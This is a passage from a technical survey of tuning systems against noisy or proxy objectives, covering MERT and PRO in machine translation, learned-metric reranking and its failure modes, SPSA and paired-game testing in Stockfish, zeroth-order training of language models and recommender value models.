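score(e) = w₁f₁(e) + w₂f₂(e) + … + w_d f_d(e)

and the system outputs the translation with the highest score. Typical systems had about 15 weights.

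The true objective is translations that people judge to be good. Nobody can collect human judgements for every set of weights that a search tries, so developers tuned the weights to an automatic metric, usually BLEU. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU measures the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in human reference translations. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the references. Researchers usually report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

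### An exact search along a line

Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the method known as MERT. It starts from some weights w, picks a direction v in which to change them, and considers all weights of the form w + γv, where γ is a single number. The score of a translation with feature list f(e) is then

w·f(e) + γ v·f(e)

For a fixed translation, both products are constants, so the score is a straight line in γ. The system outputs the translation whose line is highest at the current γ, so the output can change only where two lines cross.

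Suppose a sentence has three possible translations with scores 1, γ and 2γ − 3. The first scores highest when γ is below 1, the second when γ is between 1 and 3, and the third when γ is above 3. The first and third scores are also equal at γ = 2, but the second is higher there, so the output doesn't change. If the metric gives the three translations 30, 50 and 40, the objective is flat at 30, jumps to 50 at γ = 1 and drops to 40 at γ = 3. A finite difference between γ = 2 and γ = 2.1 would give a slope of zero. The two points where the output changes are enough to show that any γ between 1 and 3 is optimal.

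MERT finds the crossing points for each tuning sentence and sorts them all into one list. Between two neighbouring points no sentence changes its translation, so BLEU is constant and one evaluation covers the interval. A thousand sentences with two changes each give at most 2,001 intervals. Almost any metric can be used, because MERT applies it only to finished sets of translations.

The search is exact only over the translations listed for each sentence. A system can produce too many translations to list, so MERT uses the hundred or so that score highest under the current weights. After tuning, the system translates every sentence again with the new weights and adds any new translations to the lists. This repeats until no new translations appear or the weights stop changing.

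The search is also exact along only one line at a time. *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* (Cer, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) compares ways of choosing which direction to search. Coordinate descent tries each weight separately and changes the one that helps most. Powell's method also goes through the weights one by one, but then adds a diagonal direction that combines the progress so far. Both methods can stop at weights that no single line search improves, even though better weights exist elsewhere, so the result depends on where the search begins.

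### Tuning the same system many times

Developers usually tuned each system once and compared the resulting BLEU scores. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) examined how much chance affected these comparisons by repeating the tuning many times for two pairs of systems. Each pair had a baseline and a system that earlier research suggested would be better.

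| | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning runs per system | 300 | 50 |
| Average test BLEU, baseline and new system | 48.4 and 49.9 | 18.5 and 18.7 |
| Standard deviation between runs, tuning sentences | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
| Standard deviation between runs, test sentences | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.2 |

For German–English, scores varied between tuning runs by about as much as the improvement. If the variation is roughly normal, the worse system will score higher about 19% of the time when each system is tuned once. Averaging three runs of each reduces this to about 6%, and averaging five to about 2%. For Chinese–English, the worse system scores higher in only about 1% of single-run comparisons, but the measured improvement could easily be 1 or 2 BLEU points instead of 1.5.

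Standard significance tests didn't detect this. They shuffle the test sentences between the two systems, which accounts for the choice of sentences but treats the weights as fixed. Clark and colleagues ran such a test on single runs chosen for being lucky or unlucky. With a lucky baseline and an unlucky new system, the p-values were 0.25 for Chinese–English and 0.95 for German–English, so neither improvement was significant. With the luck reversed, both improvements were significant, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.003.

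Clark and colleagues advise tuning and testing each system at least three times, and more often when the expected improvement is small. With five runs per system, the German–English p-value still ranged from 0.001 to 0.38, depending on the runs. For manual review, they recommend reading translations from the system with the median score. For the Chinese–English baseline, the best of three runs would typically score about 0.4 BLEU above the usual result because of the winner's curse.

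### Restarts, random directions and smoothing

The oldest remedy is to restart the search from several random sets of weights and keep the result with the best tuning score. The Chinese–English baseline in Clark and colleagues' experiment used 20 restarts in every round, and its test scores still had a standard deviation of 0.5. Its tuning scores varied less than half as much, and for German–English the variation in tuning scores rounds to zero. Different runs had evidently found weights that scored almost equally well on the tuning sentences but differed more on new ones. More restarts can't help choose between such weights, because the results are compared only by tuning score. The fixed tuning sentences have the same effect as the fixed seeds in the reward-schedule search.

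Cer and colleagues instead changed the directions of the line searches, drawing each component from a standard normal distribution so that every search changed all the weights at once. They expected this to work better than Powell's method, which assumes that successive searches stay in the same valley. But an exact line search often jumps to another valley, where the directions Powell's method has built up are no longer useful.

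Cer and colleagues also smoothed the objective. Along a line, a stretch with a BLEU score of 39 may lie between stretches that score below 10. Weights from such a narrow peak are unlikely to work on other sentences, but plain MERT would choose them. They therefore gave each stretch either the average or the worst score in a window of three, five or seven neighbouring stretches. With a window of three and neighbours at exactly 10, the peak would score about 20 under averaging and 10 under the worst-score rule.

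The table shows some of their BLEU scores for Chinese–English translation.

| Search | Smoothing | Tuning set | 2003 test set | 2005 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | none | 31.0 | 30.8 | 29.6 |
| Powell's method | none | 30.6 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| Random directions | none | 31.7 | 31.8 | 30.2 |
| Coordinate descent | average of 3 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Powell's method | average of 5 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 30.3 |
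| Random directions | average of 7 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Random directions | worst of 7 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 30.7 |

Random directions scored 0.98 BLEU higher than coordinate descent on the 2003 test set and 0.61 higher on the 2005 set. Smoothing brought the other two methods to about the same level but did not reliably improve random directions further.

Smoothing usually lowers performance slightly on the tuning data, but here the tuning scores rose too. Cer and colleagues explain that the search uses only the listed translations, while the reported score comes from translating the sentences again, so the tuning score is partly a test on new translations. Smoothing may also have kept the search from getting stuck on narrow peaks in poor regions.

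These results predate Clark and colleagues' experiment and give one score per setting. The last two rows of the table differ by more than two BLEU points, although they use the same search and window size. Averaging over seven stretches may be harmful, but one unlucky tuning run could also explain part of the difference. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single row, because all twelve smoothed versions of coordinate descent and Powell's method beat their unsmoothed baselines on the tuning set.

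### Replacing the metric with a smooth one

Another approach turns the scores into probabilities, with each translation's probability proportional to exp(score), and optimises the expected metric instead of counting only the highest-scoring translation. In the example with lines 1, γ and 2γ − 3, the second translation has a probability of about 58% at γ = 2. The expected metric rises from 43.6 at γ = 2 to 43.8 at γ = 2.1, while the real metric stays flat. Cer and colleagues report that Zens and colleagues (2007) achieved substantially better test scores this way, with slightly worse scores on the tuning data. However, the calculation needs a metric for single sentences, and BLEU applies to a whole set. Averaging the BLEU scores of single sentences gives a different number, so designers have to use an approximation.

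Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, replaced the line search with a classifier that learns from pairs of translations. For the French sentence "il ne va pas", one of their examples gives "he goes not" the features (2, 4) and a quality of 0.28, and "she not go" the features (6, 1) and a quality of 0.12. The better translation gets the higher score if

w · [(2, 4) − (6, 1)] = w · (−4, 3) > 0

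Weights of (−2, 1) give 11, which is positive, so they rank the pair correctly. The classifier is trained on many such differences, each labeled with which translation is better, to find weights that get the signs right. Hopkins and May used logistic regression, whose loss for this pair is log(1 + exp(−w · (−4, 3))). This loss falls smoothly as the better translation's lead grows, and language-model reward models use the same kind of loss.

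Their method, PRO (pairwise ranking optimisation), draws 5,000 random pairs of candidate translations per sentence and drops those that differ in quality by less than 0.05, as measured by BLEU+1, a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences. It then keeps the 50 remaining pairs with the largest differences, because separating good translations from bad ones matters more than making small distinctions.

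PRO did about as well as MERT in all six comparisons with 15 or 19 weights. Its test score was between 0.1 BLEU lower and 0.8 BLEU higher, even though MERT optimised BLEU directly and PRO optimised only a stand-in for it. Over five tuning runs of one Urdu–English system, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.05 with PRO and 0.13 with MERT. Some of this stability may come from PRO's small updates rather than its smooth loss. In each round, PRO moves the weights only a tenth of the way towards the classifier's new solution, which would make any method more stable.

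PRO had a larger advantage with more parameters. When Hopkins and May added hundreds or thousands of features, MERT chose such poor weights that BLEU stayed near zero in every round, while PRO kept working with up to 6,333 features. In their tests on artificial data with known weights, PRO recovered the weights almost perfectly for 10 to 1,000 parameters, but MERT quickly lost the ability to do so as the number grew. MERT searches exactly along each line, but this helps little when there are so many directions to choose from.

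More parameters also make it easier to fit the peculiarities of the tuning sentences. On one Urdu–English system, the extra features raised PRO's tuning score by 1.2 BLEU but lowered its test score by 0.1. On other systems, they raised the test score by up to 1.3 BLEU.

### What people thought of the tuned systems

Even a perfect search would only find the weights with the best BLEU score. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, doesn't measure whether the output leaves out information, and allows matching phrases in almost any order. Researchers therefore developed metrics that agreed better with human judgements of existing translations, and expected tuning to them to produce better systems.

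Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested this by tuning Chinese–English and Arabic–English systems to different metrics, including BLEU, TERp, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into a reference, and METEOR, which matches words, allowing for synonyms and word stems. For each pair of systems, people saw both translations of 200 sentences alongside a human reference and chose the output that was easier to read and conveyed the meaning better.

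For Chinese, people chose the BLEU-tuned system over the TERp-tuned one for 57.5% of sentences (p = 0.02), although earlier work had found that TERp agrees better with human judgement. For Arabic, those two systems did practically equally well, but people chose the BLEU-tuned system for 62% of sentences (p < 0.001) over one tuned to a version of METEOR whose parameters had been chosen to match human rankings. For Chinese, tuning to that version of METEOR worked better than tuning to TERp and about as well as tuning to BLEU.

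The study made 25 such comparisons, so a single p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence, but the Arabic result is too strong to be explained by the number of comparisons. Cer and colleagues conclude that a metric's agreement with human judgement doesn't guarantee a good tuning target. Agreement is established only for the translations it was measured on, and tuning produces different ones.

A poor search could also explain why the TERp-tuned systems did worse. Over five tuning runs, their BLEU scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, compared with 0.3 for the BLEU-tuned systems, so the search was clearly less reliable when tuning to TERp. Even so, the TERp-tuned Chinese system scored much better on TERp than the BLEU-tuned one (72.2 against 77.3, where lower is better). People still chose the BLEU-tuned system more often, so the gap between TERp and human judgment probably accounts for at least part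 of the result.

### Choosing translations with a learned metric

Current systems translate with large language models, and the newer metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Some of these metrics need no reference translation, so a system can use them to choose its output directly. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had language models of five sizes produce up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest score from CometKiwi, a learned metric. This method doesn't change the model's weights, but it optimizes the output against the metric, as tuning does.

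For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 text segments per model size. Choosing the output from 1,024 translations instead of 1 raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. Human reference translations averaged 73.5. Across six widely used language pairs, including this one, BLEU rose only until about 16 to 32 translations and then fell slightly. For Japanese at least, it would have been wrong to conclude from BLEU that the selection had stopped helping. However, the annotators didn't rate outputs chosen from intermediate numbers of translations, so they would have missed a peak in between.

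When the models translated from English into Icelandic, a language they were weaker in, selection favoured output in the wrong language. In one example, CometKiwi's score rose from 0.30 for a single translation to 0.80 for the best of 1,024, which was almost entirely in Chinese. The Chinese sentence is useless to someone who needs Icelandic, but it conveyed most of the meaning, whereas the Icelandic output had been close to gibberish from the start. This may explain the high score. Scores on the other learned metrics that Tan and colleagues used as a check also kept rising, even though those metrics were given a correct Icelandic translation. Scores on the simple word- and character-overlap metrics fell sharply for every model except the largest.

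In both cases, learned metrics rose while overlap metrics fell when the number of translations was high. The fall was slight for the common languages and sharp for Icelandic. People confirmed the gain in Japanese, but the failure in Icelandic was obvious from the output.

Learned metrics with similar training data and designs can have the same blind spots, which can limit the common practice of checking results with a second learned metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured this for English–Chinese translation. The system generated 20 translations and chose the one that the metric COMET rated as most similar, on average, to the others. COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Selecting by a different learned metric, BLEURT, also distorted the COMET scores, though less. The paper found the same kind of distortion when comparing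 COMET with human ratings. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) also found that learned metrics overrate translations that another learned metric has selected.

One remedy is to choose translations with several metrics together, which did better than a single metric in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluations. Pombal and colleagues instead correct the evaluation. They learn how the selecting metric relates to other metrics on translations it didn't help choose, then use the other metrics to predict what its score should be. The corrected score ranked systems more accurately for most of the language pairs they tested. The correction can't help much if the other metrics make the same mistake, as all the learned ones did for Icelandic.

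A more recent alternative is to choose a translation by comparing the candidates directly. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that does this in a round-robin vote, and reports much higher correlation with human judgement than for standard metric-based selection. WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, doesn't rely on automatic metrics for its final result. When Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that these might favour systems that choose their output with a metric, and said that the official ranking would come from human evaluation.

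## Chess engines: tuning evaluation functions by playing games

Chess programmers can measure their goal more directly than translation developers can, by playing two versions of a program against each other and counting the wins. A chess engine looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and applies an evaluation function to the positions it reaches. For decades this function was usually a weighted sum of features such as an extra bishop or an exposed king. Developers can fit the weights so that the evaluations predict the results of recorded games, which takes little computation and has little noise but is only a proxy for playing strength. They can also play matches between programs with different weights, which measures strength directly but with a lot of noise.

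### Predicting the results of recorded games

Fitting to recorded games is known as Texel tuning, after the engine whose author, Peter Österlund, explained it in 2014. Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces the idea to Michael Buro's work on the board game Othello in 1995. The developer collects positions from finished games and labels each with the result R for White: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A logistic curve, given by the Chessprogramming wiki, turns an evaluation of s pawns into an expected result:

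p(s) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−s/4))

An advantage of one pawn gives p(s) = 0.64, and three pawns give 0.85. Fitting finds the weights that minimise the average of (R − p(s))² over all positions. This objective is smooth, so gradient methods can adjust any number of weights at once.

Luck still affects the game results, but every candidate setting is scored on the same results. Suppose one setting evaluates a position at 1.0 and another at 1.1. If White won the game, their squared errors are 0.130 and 0.120, and if White lost, they are 0.410 and 0.427. The result changes each error by about 0.3, but it changes the difference between them by less than 0.03, and only the difference matters when choosing between the two settings.

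An evaluation function can predict results well and still lead to bad moves. Suppose rooks mostly reach the opponent's second rank in games that are already won for reasons the other features miss. Fitting will credit the rook's position for those wins, and the engine will then send rooks there when it doesn't help. More recorded games of the same kind would make the estimate of this weight more precise without correcting it. According to the wiki, Texel tuning also works less well once the evaluation is combined with search, and it can't tune the search itself, such as when to stop searching an unpromising line. Match play tests the evaluation and search together, so it can be used to tune both.

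### How many games a small improvement needs

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is D points stronger than the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). When the players are nearly equal, each extra point adds ln(10)/1600 to the expected score, or about 0.144 percentage points, so a 2-Elo improvement raises it from 50% to about 50.29%.

The result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.5 if there are no draws and 0.3 if 64% of games are drawn. The standard error after n games is the standard deviation divided by √n, so reducing it to 0.29 percentage points, or about 2 Elo, takes about 30,000 games without draws and 11,000 at the 64% draw rate. A change that adds no strength would still appear to gain 2 Elo or more about 16% of the time. Reducing this to about 2% takes four times as many games.

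CMA-ES with 15 parameters draws twelve candidates per round, so measuring every candidate this well, at 30,000 games each, would take 360,000 games for a single round.

### SPSA takes a small step after every result

SPSA doesn't try to measure any candidate accurately. Joona Kiiski, a developer of the open-source engine Stockfish, used a close relative of it, and Kiiski (2011), in *Stockfish's Tuning Method*, credits the approach with a gain of 40 to 70 Elo. Kiiski later released a program for standard SPSA under the username zamar, *SPSA Tuner for Stockfish Chess Engine*. Each iteration has four steps:

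1. Draw a random sign Δᵢ, either +1 or −1, for each parameter θᵢ.
2. Create two versions of the engine, one with parameters θ + cΔ and one with θ − cΔ.
3. Let them play. The result m is 1 if the plus version wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a draw.
4. Change each parameter to θᵢ + RcmΔᵢ, which moves it a small fraction R of the perturbation towards the winner's value.

In Kiiski's example, a parameter starts at 100, the perturbation c is 20 and R is 0.002. If the engine using 120 beats the engine using 80, the parameter moves to 100.04. Kiiski tuned 7 to 35 parameters together over 30,000 to 100,000 very fast games. He drew the perturbations from a normal distribution instead of using random signs.

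One match is enough for all parameters because of the random signs. Let gⱼ be the rate at which the expected result changes with parameter j. For small c, the expected result of the match is about 2c Σ gⱼΔⱼ. Step 4 multiplies the result by Δᵢ, which gives

2c (gᵢ + Σ gⱼΔⱼΔᵢ)

where the sum now runs over all parameters other than i. Each term in it is positive as often as negative, so over many games the sum averages out and the part proportional to gᵢ remains. Ordinary finite differences would need a separate match for each parameter.

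The other parameters add noise to each step, but in chess this noise is tiny compared with the randomness of game results. If each of 20 parameters makes a difference of 3 Elo between its two settings, and the signs are random, the two versions typically differ by about 13 Elo. This changes the expected m by about 0.04, while the standard deviation of m is about 0.7 when half the games are drawn. Estimating 20 slopes therefore takes hardly more games than estimating one.

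Both c and R change during a run. The usual schedule, as given by the Chessprogramming wiki, is

c_k = c₀ / (k + 1)^0.101 and a_k = a₀ / (A + k + 1)^0.602

with R_k = a_k/c_k². The constant A keeps the earliest steps from being too large. With A = 3,000 and 30,000 iterations, c falls to about 35% of its initial value and a to about 24%. The settings depend on the planned length, so Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the project's guide for contributors, warns against changing the number of games during a run.

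### Bad step sizes and insensitive parameters

Kiiski's example also shows how a run can fail. Suppose the steps stay at 0.04 and the run lasts 50,000 games, half of them draws. If the engine with 120 is a constant 3 Elo stronger than the one with 80, the parameter rises by about 17 on average, and luck adds a random displacement with a standard deviation of about 6. If the difference is only 0.3 Elo, the average rise falls to 1.7 but the standard deviation is still about 6, so the final value is weak evidence of which direction was better.

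Increasing c helps because it increases the strength difference between the two versions. Doubling c doubles both the size of each step and the average m, so the useful movement becomes four times as large and the random movement only twice as large. But if c is too large, both versions are bad and far from the current setting, and the better one may not be on the side where the optimum is. For evaluation parameters, zamar recommends a final c of 0.04 pawns and a final R of 0.002, with a larger c for parameters that have little effect.

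A larger R moves the parameter to a good value faster, but the same large steps then move it away again at random. If R is too small, the run ends before the parameter has moved far enough. Stockfish's guide advises stopping a run if the values have barely changed after a few thousand games, which it says usually happens because c is too small for its effect to stand out from the noise.

With many parameters, Kiiski saw strength rise at first, while the important ones approached good values. It then declined as the unimportant ones continued to wander, so the developer had to stop at a suitable moment. Tuning every entry of a piece-square table, which gives a piece a different value on each square, was hopeless because each entry mattered so little. Kiiski instead adjusted whole tables with two numbers:

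new value = old value + bias + old value × amplitude / 100

With a bias of 3 and an amplitude of 10, an entry of 40 becomes 47. This replaces 64 parameters that hardly affect the result with two that have a larger effect.

### Common random numbers and paired games

Another way to reduce noise is to expose both versions to the same luck. Suppose Y₊ and Y₋ are the scores measured at θ + μ and θ − μ, each with noise variance σ² and with a correlation of ρ between them. The central difference estimates the slope as (Y₊ − Y₋)/(2μ). The variance of Y₊ − Y₋ is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², and dividing by (2μ)² gives

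noise variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (2μ²)

Two independent measurements have correlation ρ = 0. Raising ρ to 0.9 cuts the variance of their difference to a tenth, a reduction that would otherwise take ten times as many measurements. The method of common random numbers raises ρ by using the same random conditions for both.

In chess, the main shared condition is the opening. Stockfish's developers run their tests on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, which plays each opening twice with the colours swapped. If the opening favours White, each version benefits once and the advantage cancels. Fishtest therefore analyses games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* reports that this saves substantial testing resources compared with treating games separately.

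Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reprints the notes on each change. Its *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists a May 2026 test from which the saving from pairing games can be calculated. The test had 55,742 games, of which 49% were drawn, so the standard deviation of a single result was 0.36. If the two games in a pair were independent, their average would have a variance of 0.064. The counts of the five possible pair scores give half as much, 0.032, which matches the formula with ρ = 0.5. Under these conditions, reducing the standard error to 2 Elo takes about 7,800 paired games, compared with 15,500 unpaired ones.

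Common random numbers reduce noise less when the score can jump than when it changes smoothly. If two versions of the engine play the same moves under the same conditions, their results are identical and the noise cancels completely. If one move differs, the rest of the game may differ too. When the chance of a differing move is proportional to the perturbation size μ, the variance of Y₊ − Y₋ is also proportional to μ, so the noise variance of the slope estimate grows as 1/μ as μ shrinks. With independent measurements, it grows faster, as 1/μ². With a smooth score, the difference in noise shrinks in proportion to μ, so the variance of the slope estimate stays bounded.

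Kocsis, Szepesvari and Winands (2005), in *RSPSA*, combined SPSA with common random numbers, antithetic variables, averaging and RPROP to make it faster. Antithetic variables pair each random draw with an opposite one so that their errors tend to cancel. RPROP gives each parameter its own step size and adjusts it according to whether successive slope estimates have the same sign. After tests on poker and the board game Lines of Action, they concluded that SPSA is a viable choice for game programs, especially for parameters that have no good specialised method. Texel tuning is such a method for evaluation weights, so their conclusion applies more to search parameters.

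### Other noisy optimisers on games

*Parallel Noisy Optimization in Front of Simulators* (Oquab, Rapin and colleagues) compared several derivative-free methods on simpler games. The main method was TBPSA, an evolution strategy that enlarges its population when recent candidates no longer clearly improve on older ones. It returns the centre of its distribution instead of the best-scoring candidate, which limits the winner's curse. TBPSA had already beaten SPSA on noisy test functions, and in a game of bluff and shooting it was the best method for tuning neural networks with 21 to 39 weights.

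TBPSA failed with a simpler, 12-parameter controller for the same game. A bandit method, which tries random candidates and remeasures the most promising ones, did very well. In the card game Flip, with 3,249 parameters, no method beat the starting strategy. TBPSA came close to matching it, then got worse.

Oquab and colleagues reproduced this drift on a one-parameter parabola with noise on only one side of the minimum. Bad candidates on the noisy side can get the best scores by luck, so the search keeps moving in that direction, as in Uchida and colleagues' tests with noise that grows with the cost. A match between two engine versions avoids this problem because any luck that helps one version hurts the other equally.

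### What Stockfish still tunes with games

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. In a match of 60,000 games, Stockfish was about 93 Elo stronger with the network than with the old evaluation, which people had designed by hand and tuned on Fishtest. The networks are much too large to tune from scratch by playing games. For version 19, the developers report training on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, another strong engine. Like Texel tuning, this fits evaluations to labelled positions, but most of the information comes from another engine's scores.

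The project still uses SPSA to tune parameters by play, including numbers that control the search. Developers have also used it to adjust small parts of a trained network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210628-1931* (2021) records that they tuned 264 parameters in the output layers over 800,000 games, with five seconds of thinking time per player. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240709-1635* (2024) describes a similar adjustment with two minutes per player plus 1.2 seconds per move, for which developers took the values after about 12,000 of a planned 120,000 games.

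Another run, described in Next Chess Move's *Update default main net to nn-1c0000000000.nnue*, tuned 623 weights from a middle layer. The developer took the values reached after about 31,000 of 60,000 planned games and changed 489 weights. By Kiiski's account, stopping early can be sensible, but so few games provide little information about hundreds of individual weights. Finding out whether the new combination was better required a separate test of 187,168 short games and 235,074 long ones, in total almost fourteen times as many as the tuning. The measured gain was about 1 Elo at both game lengths.

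### The test a change must pass

Stockfish tests each change with a sequential probability ratio test, which decides between two hypotheses about how much playing strength the change adds. As games finish, the test computes the log-likelihood ratio of the results under the higher gain to those under the lower one. The change passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. These limits equal ±ln(0.95/0.05) and give an error rate of about 5% in each direction. The test stops early when the results are clear, so it usually needs fewer games than a test of fixed length.

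A change meant to improve play is first tested in games with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it is tested again in games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the two hypotheses as gains of 0 and 2 for the short test, and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one. Code simplifications use −1.75 and 0.25 in both tests, so they can pass without improving play.

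These figures are in normalised Elo, which divides the lead in score by the noise per game so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on how many games are drawn. In the May 2026 test, a loss of 1.5 ordinary Elo equalled 2.95 normalised Elo, so a gain of 2 normalised Elo was about 1 ordinary Elo.

The test uses new games, so luck during tuning doesn't carry over into it. But it has its own winner's curse, because developers submit many changes. Of 1,000 changes that gain nothing at either speed, about 50 would pass the short test and fewer than three would pass both. More would pass if developers could freely combine changes that failed separately with slightly positive scores and retest them as one. Under Stockfish's guide, they may combine only two at a time.

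Passing a test at one speed doesn't guarantee a gain at another. In November 2025, a developer retuned the search parameters after the engine's network changed. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) gives the results of four tests. The Elo figures below are calculated from the win and loss counts, and their 95% ranges assume a fixed number of games.

| Time control | Games | Gain in Elo | Result |
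|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 108,320 | −0.3 ± 1.1 | failed |
| Long | 43,272 | 2.6 ± 1.5 | passed |
| Very long | 22,714 | 4.0 ± 2.0 | passed |
| Very long, several processor threads | 11,868 | 7.2 ± 2.7 | passed |

The gains in the last three rows are probably somewhat too high, because a test that stops on success tends to stop after a lucky stretch. But the difference between short and long games is too large to be mostly luck, and according to the note, the benefit increases with thinking time. The parameters tuned in May 2026 also passed two tests at an even longer time control but lost 1.5 ± 1.5 Elo in short games.

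Match play therefore has a proxy gap too. Short games take little compute, but a developer who tuned only on them would have rejected both changes, however many games the test used. Long games reduce this gap but take much more compute per game. They are still played against a nearly identical engine, and the result may differ against other opponents.

The developers sometimes accept a change that fails the short test, as in these two cases, but they also enforce the rules. In May 2026 they removed a change already in the code because it had passed only a long test meant for simplifications (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, 2026).

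### Training language models by perturbing their weights

Some researchers train language models with the same kind of search, which they call zeroth-order optimisation. They randomly perturb the weights and compare the resulting loss with the loss from the opposite perturbation or from the original weights. This avoids backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, which keeps many intermediate results in memory. In *The Cost of Mismatch*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured peak memory use for a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 4.2 gigabytes with their zeroth-order method and 10.4 gigabytes with the gradient version.

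In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models*, Galatolo, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose better perturbations. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on human preferences and updated its reward model after each round. Successive updates to the language model were similar to each other and nearly at right angles to the reward model's updates. Their method, ZOPrO, therefore starts each round with perturbations close to the language model's previous update, then gradually replaces them with random directions at right angles to the reward model's last change.

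The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. Galatolo and colleagues measured angles of about 90 ± 5 degrees after reducing the weights to 10,000 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are typically within about one degree of a right angle anyway. Excluding the reward model's direction removes only one direction from a huge space, so any speed-up probably comes from reusing the previous update. ZOPrO raised the reward in summarisation, translation and conversation, but did not match some of the best gradient-based methods.

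Chen and colleagues studied the noise in such comparisons for models that learn to solve problems with automatically checkable answers. In standard reinforcement learning, each model being compared generates its own answers, so the two measurements have independent noise. They bound the noise variance of the whole slope estimate by 2dσ²/μ² when it is computed from the difference between θ + μu and θ, where u is a random direction in d dimensions. The alternative is to collect answers once from the original model, weight them by reward, and score both models on the same answers from this fixed set, as in Texel tuning.

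The measured variances followed the formula closely. With independently drawn answers, reducing μ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the noise variance per parameter from 230 to 24,900 for reinforcement learning, and from 277 to 27,600 when the two measurements used different samples from the fixed set. When both measurements used the same sample, the variance stayed between 0.02 and 0.04.

Chen and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 52.2% accuracy, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. ZO-BOLT uses the fixed set of weighted answers, and ZO-GRPO is a zeroth-order version of a common reinforcement-learning method that reuses answers from a recent copy of the model.

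| Method | Data for the two measurements | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-BOLT | same | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| ZO-BOLT | different | 49.4% | 41.8% |
| ZO-GRPO | same | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| ZO-GRPO | different | 53.1% | 44.8% |

The best accuracy is subject to the winner's curse, but the difference in final accuracy is even larger. With different data, both methods ended well below the starting point. Even with the same data, the zeroth-order search didn't always come close to gradient training. ZO-BOLT achieved 98% of the gain from gradient training in this setting, but only 21% for another model on the harder MATH problems.

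Sharing answers also changes what the search optimises. A model trained by reinforcement learning should do well on the answers it generates itself, and these change with its parameters. Answers from an earlier model can be used to measure how likely the new one is to repeat them, but not to find out what else it would write. Reweighting the answers can correct for this in principle, but Chen and colleagues point out that the variance of the reweighting factors can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, which brings back the noise that sharing was meant to remove.

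## Recommender systems: tuning ranking weights with live experiments

A recommender system decides which posts or videos each person sees. Chess developers can make a measurement more precise by playing more games, but a company that runs a recommender system has to measure on real users. Because it has a limited number of users, it can test only a few settings, and the results are noisy.

A recommender system usually contains several machine-learning models that each predict how likely a viewer is to do something with an item, such as click or comment. A value model uses adjustable weights and rules to combine these predictions into one score, and the system ranks items by that score. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes tuning the value model of Facebook's News Feed.

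Suppose the score is the probability of a click plus w times the probability of a comment. Post A has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, and post B has 20% and 3%. B ranks above A once w exceeds 5, so the order for one viewer changes abruptly at that point, as the chosen translation did in MERT. The average outcome over millions of viewers usually changes smoothly with w, which makes the search easier.

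The true objective is some lasting benefit to users, which nobody can predict for each item. Letham and Bakshy explain that terms in the value model may instead target statistical surrogates, which are short-term outcomes that developers expect to improve long-term ones. For example, a team might maximise a measure of meaningful interactions while keeping other engagement metrics within limits.

A/B tests randomly assign groups of users to different settings and compare the results. One test can take millions of users and several days. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) report that the measurement error in such systems is about as large as the effects being measured.

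### Choosing the next setting

Bayesian optimisation suits this problem because it uses every past result to choose the next test. It usually models the outcome with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown outcomes at all settings as jointly normal. A common choice for the covariance between the outcomes at settings x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−½ Σ ((xⱼ − xⱼ′)/ℓⱼ)²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the outcome at any one setting before testing. The length scale ℓⱼ is how far parameter j has to change before the outcome changes substantially. The software estimates both from the data.

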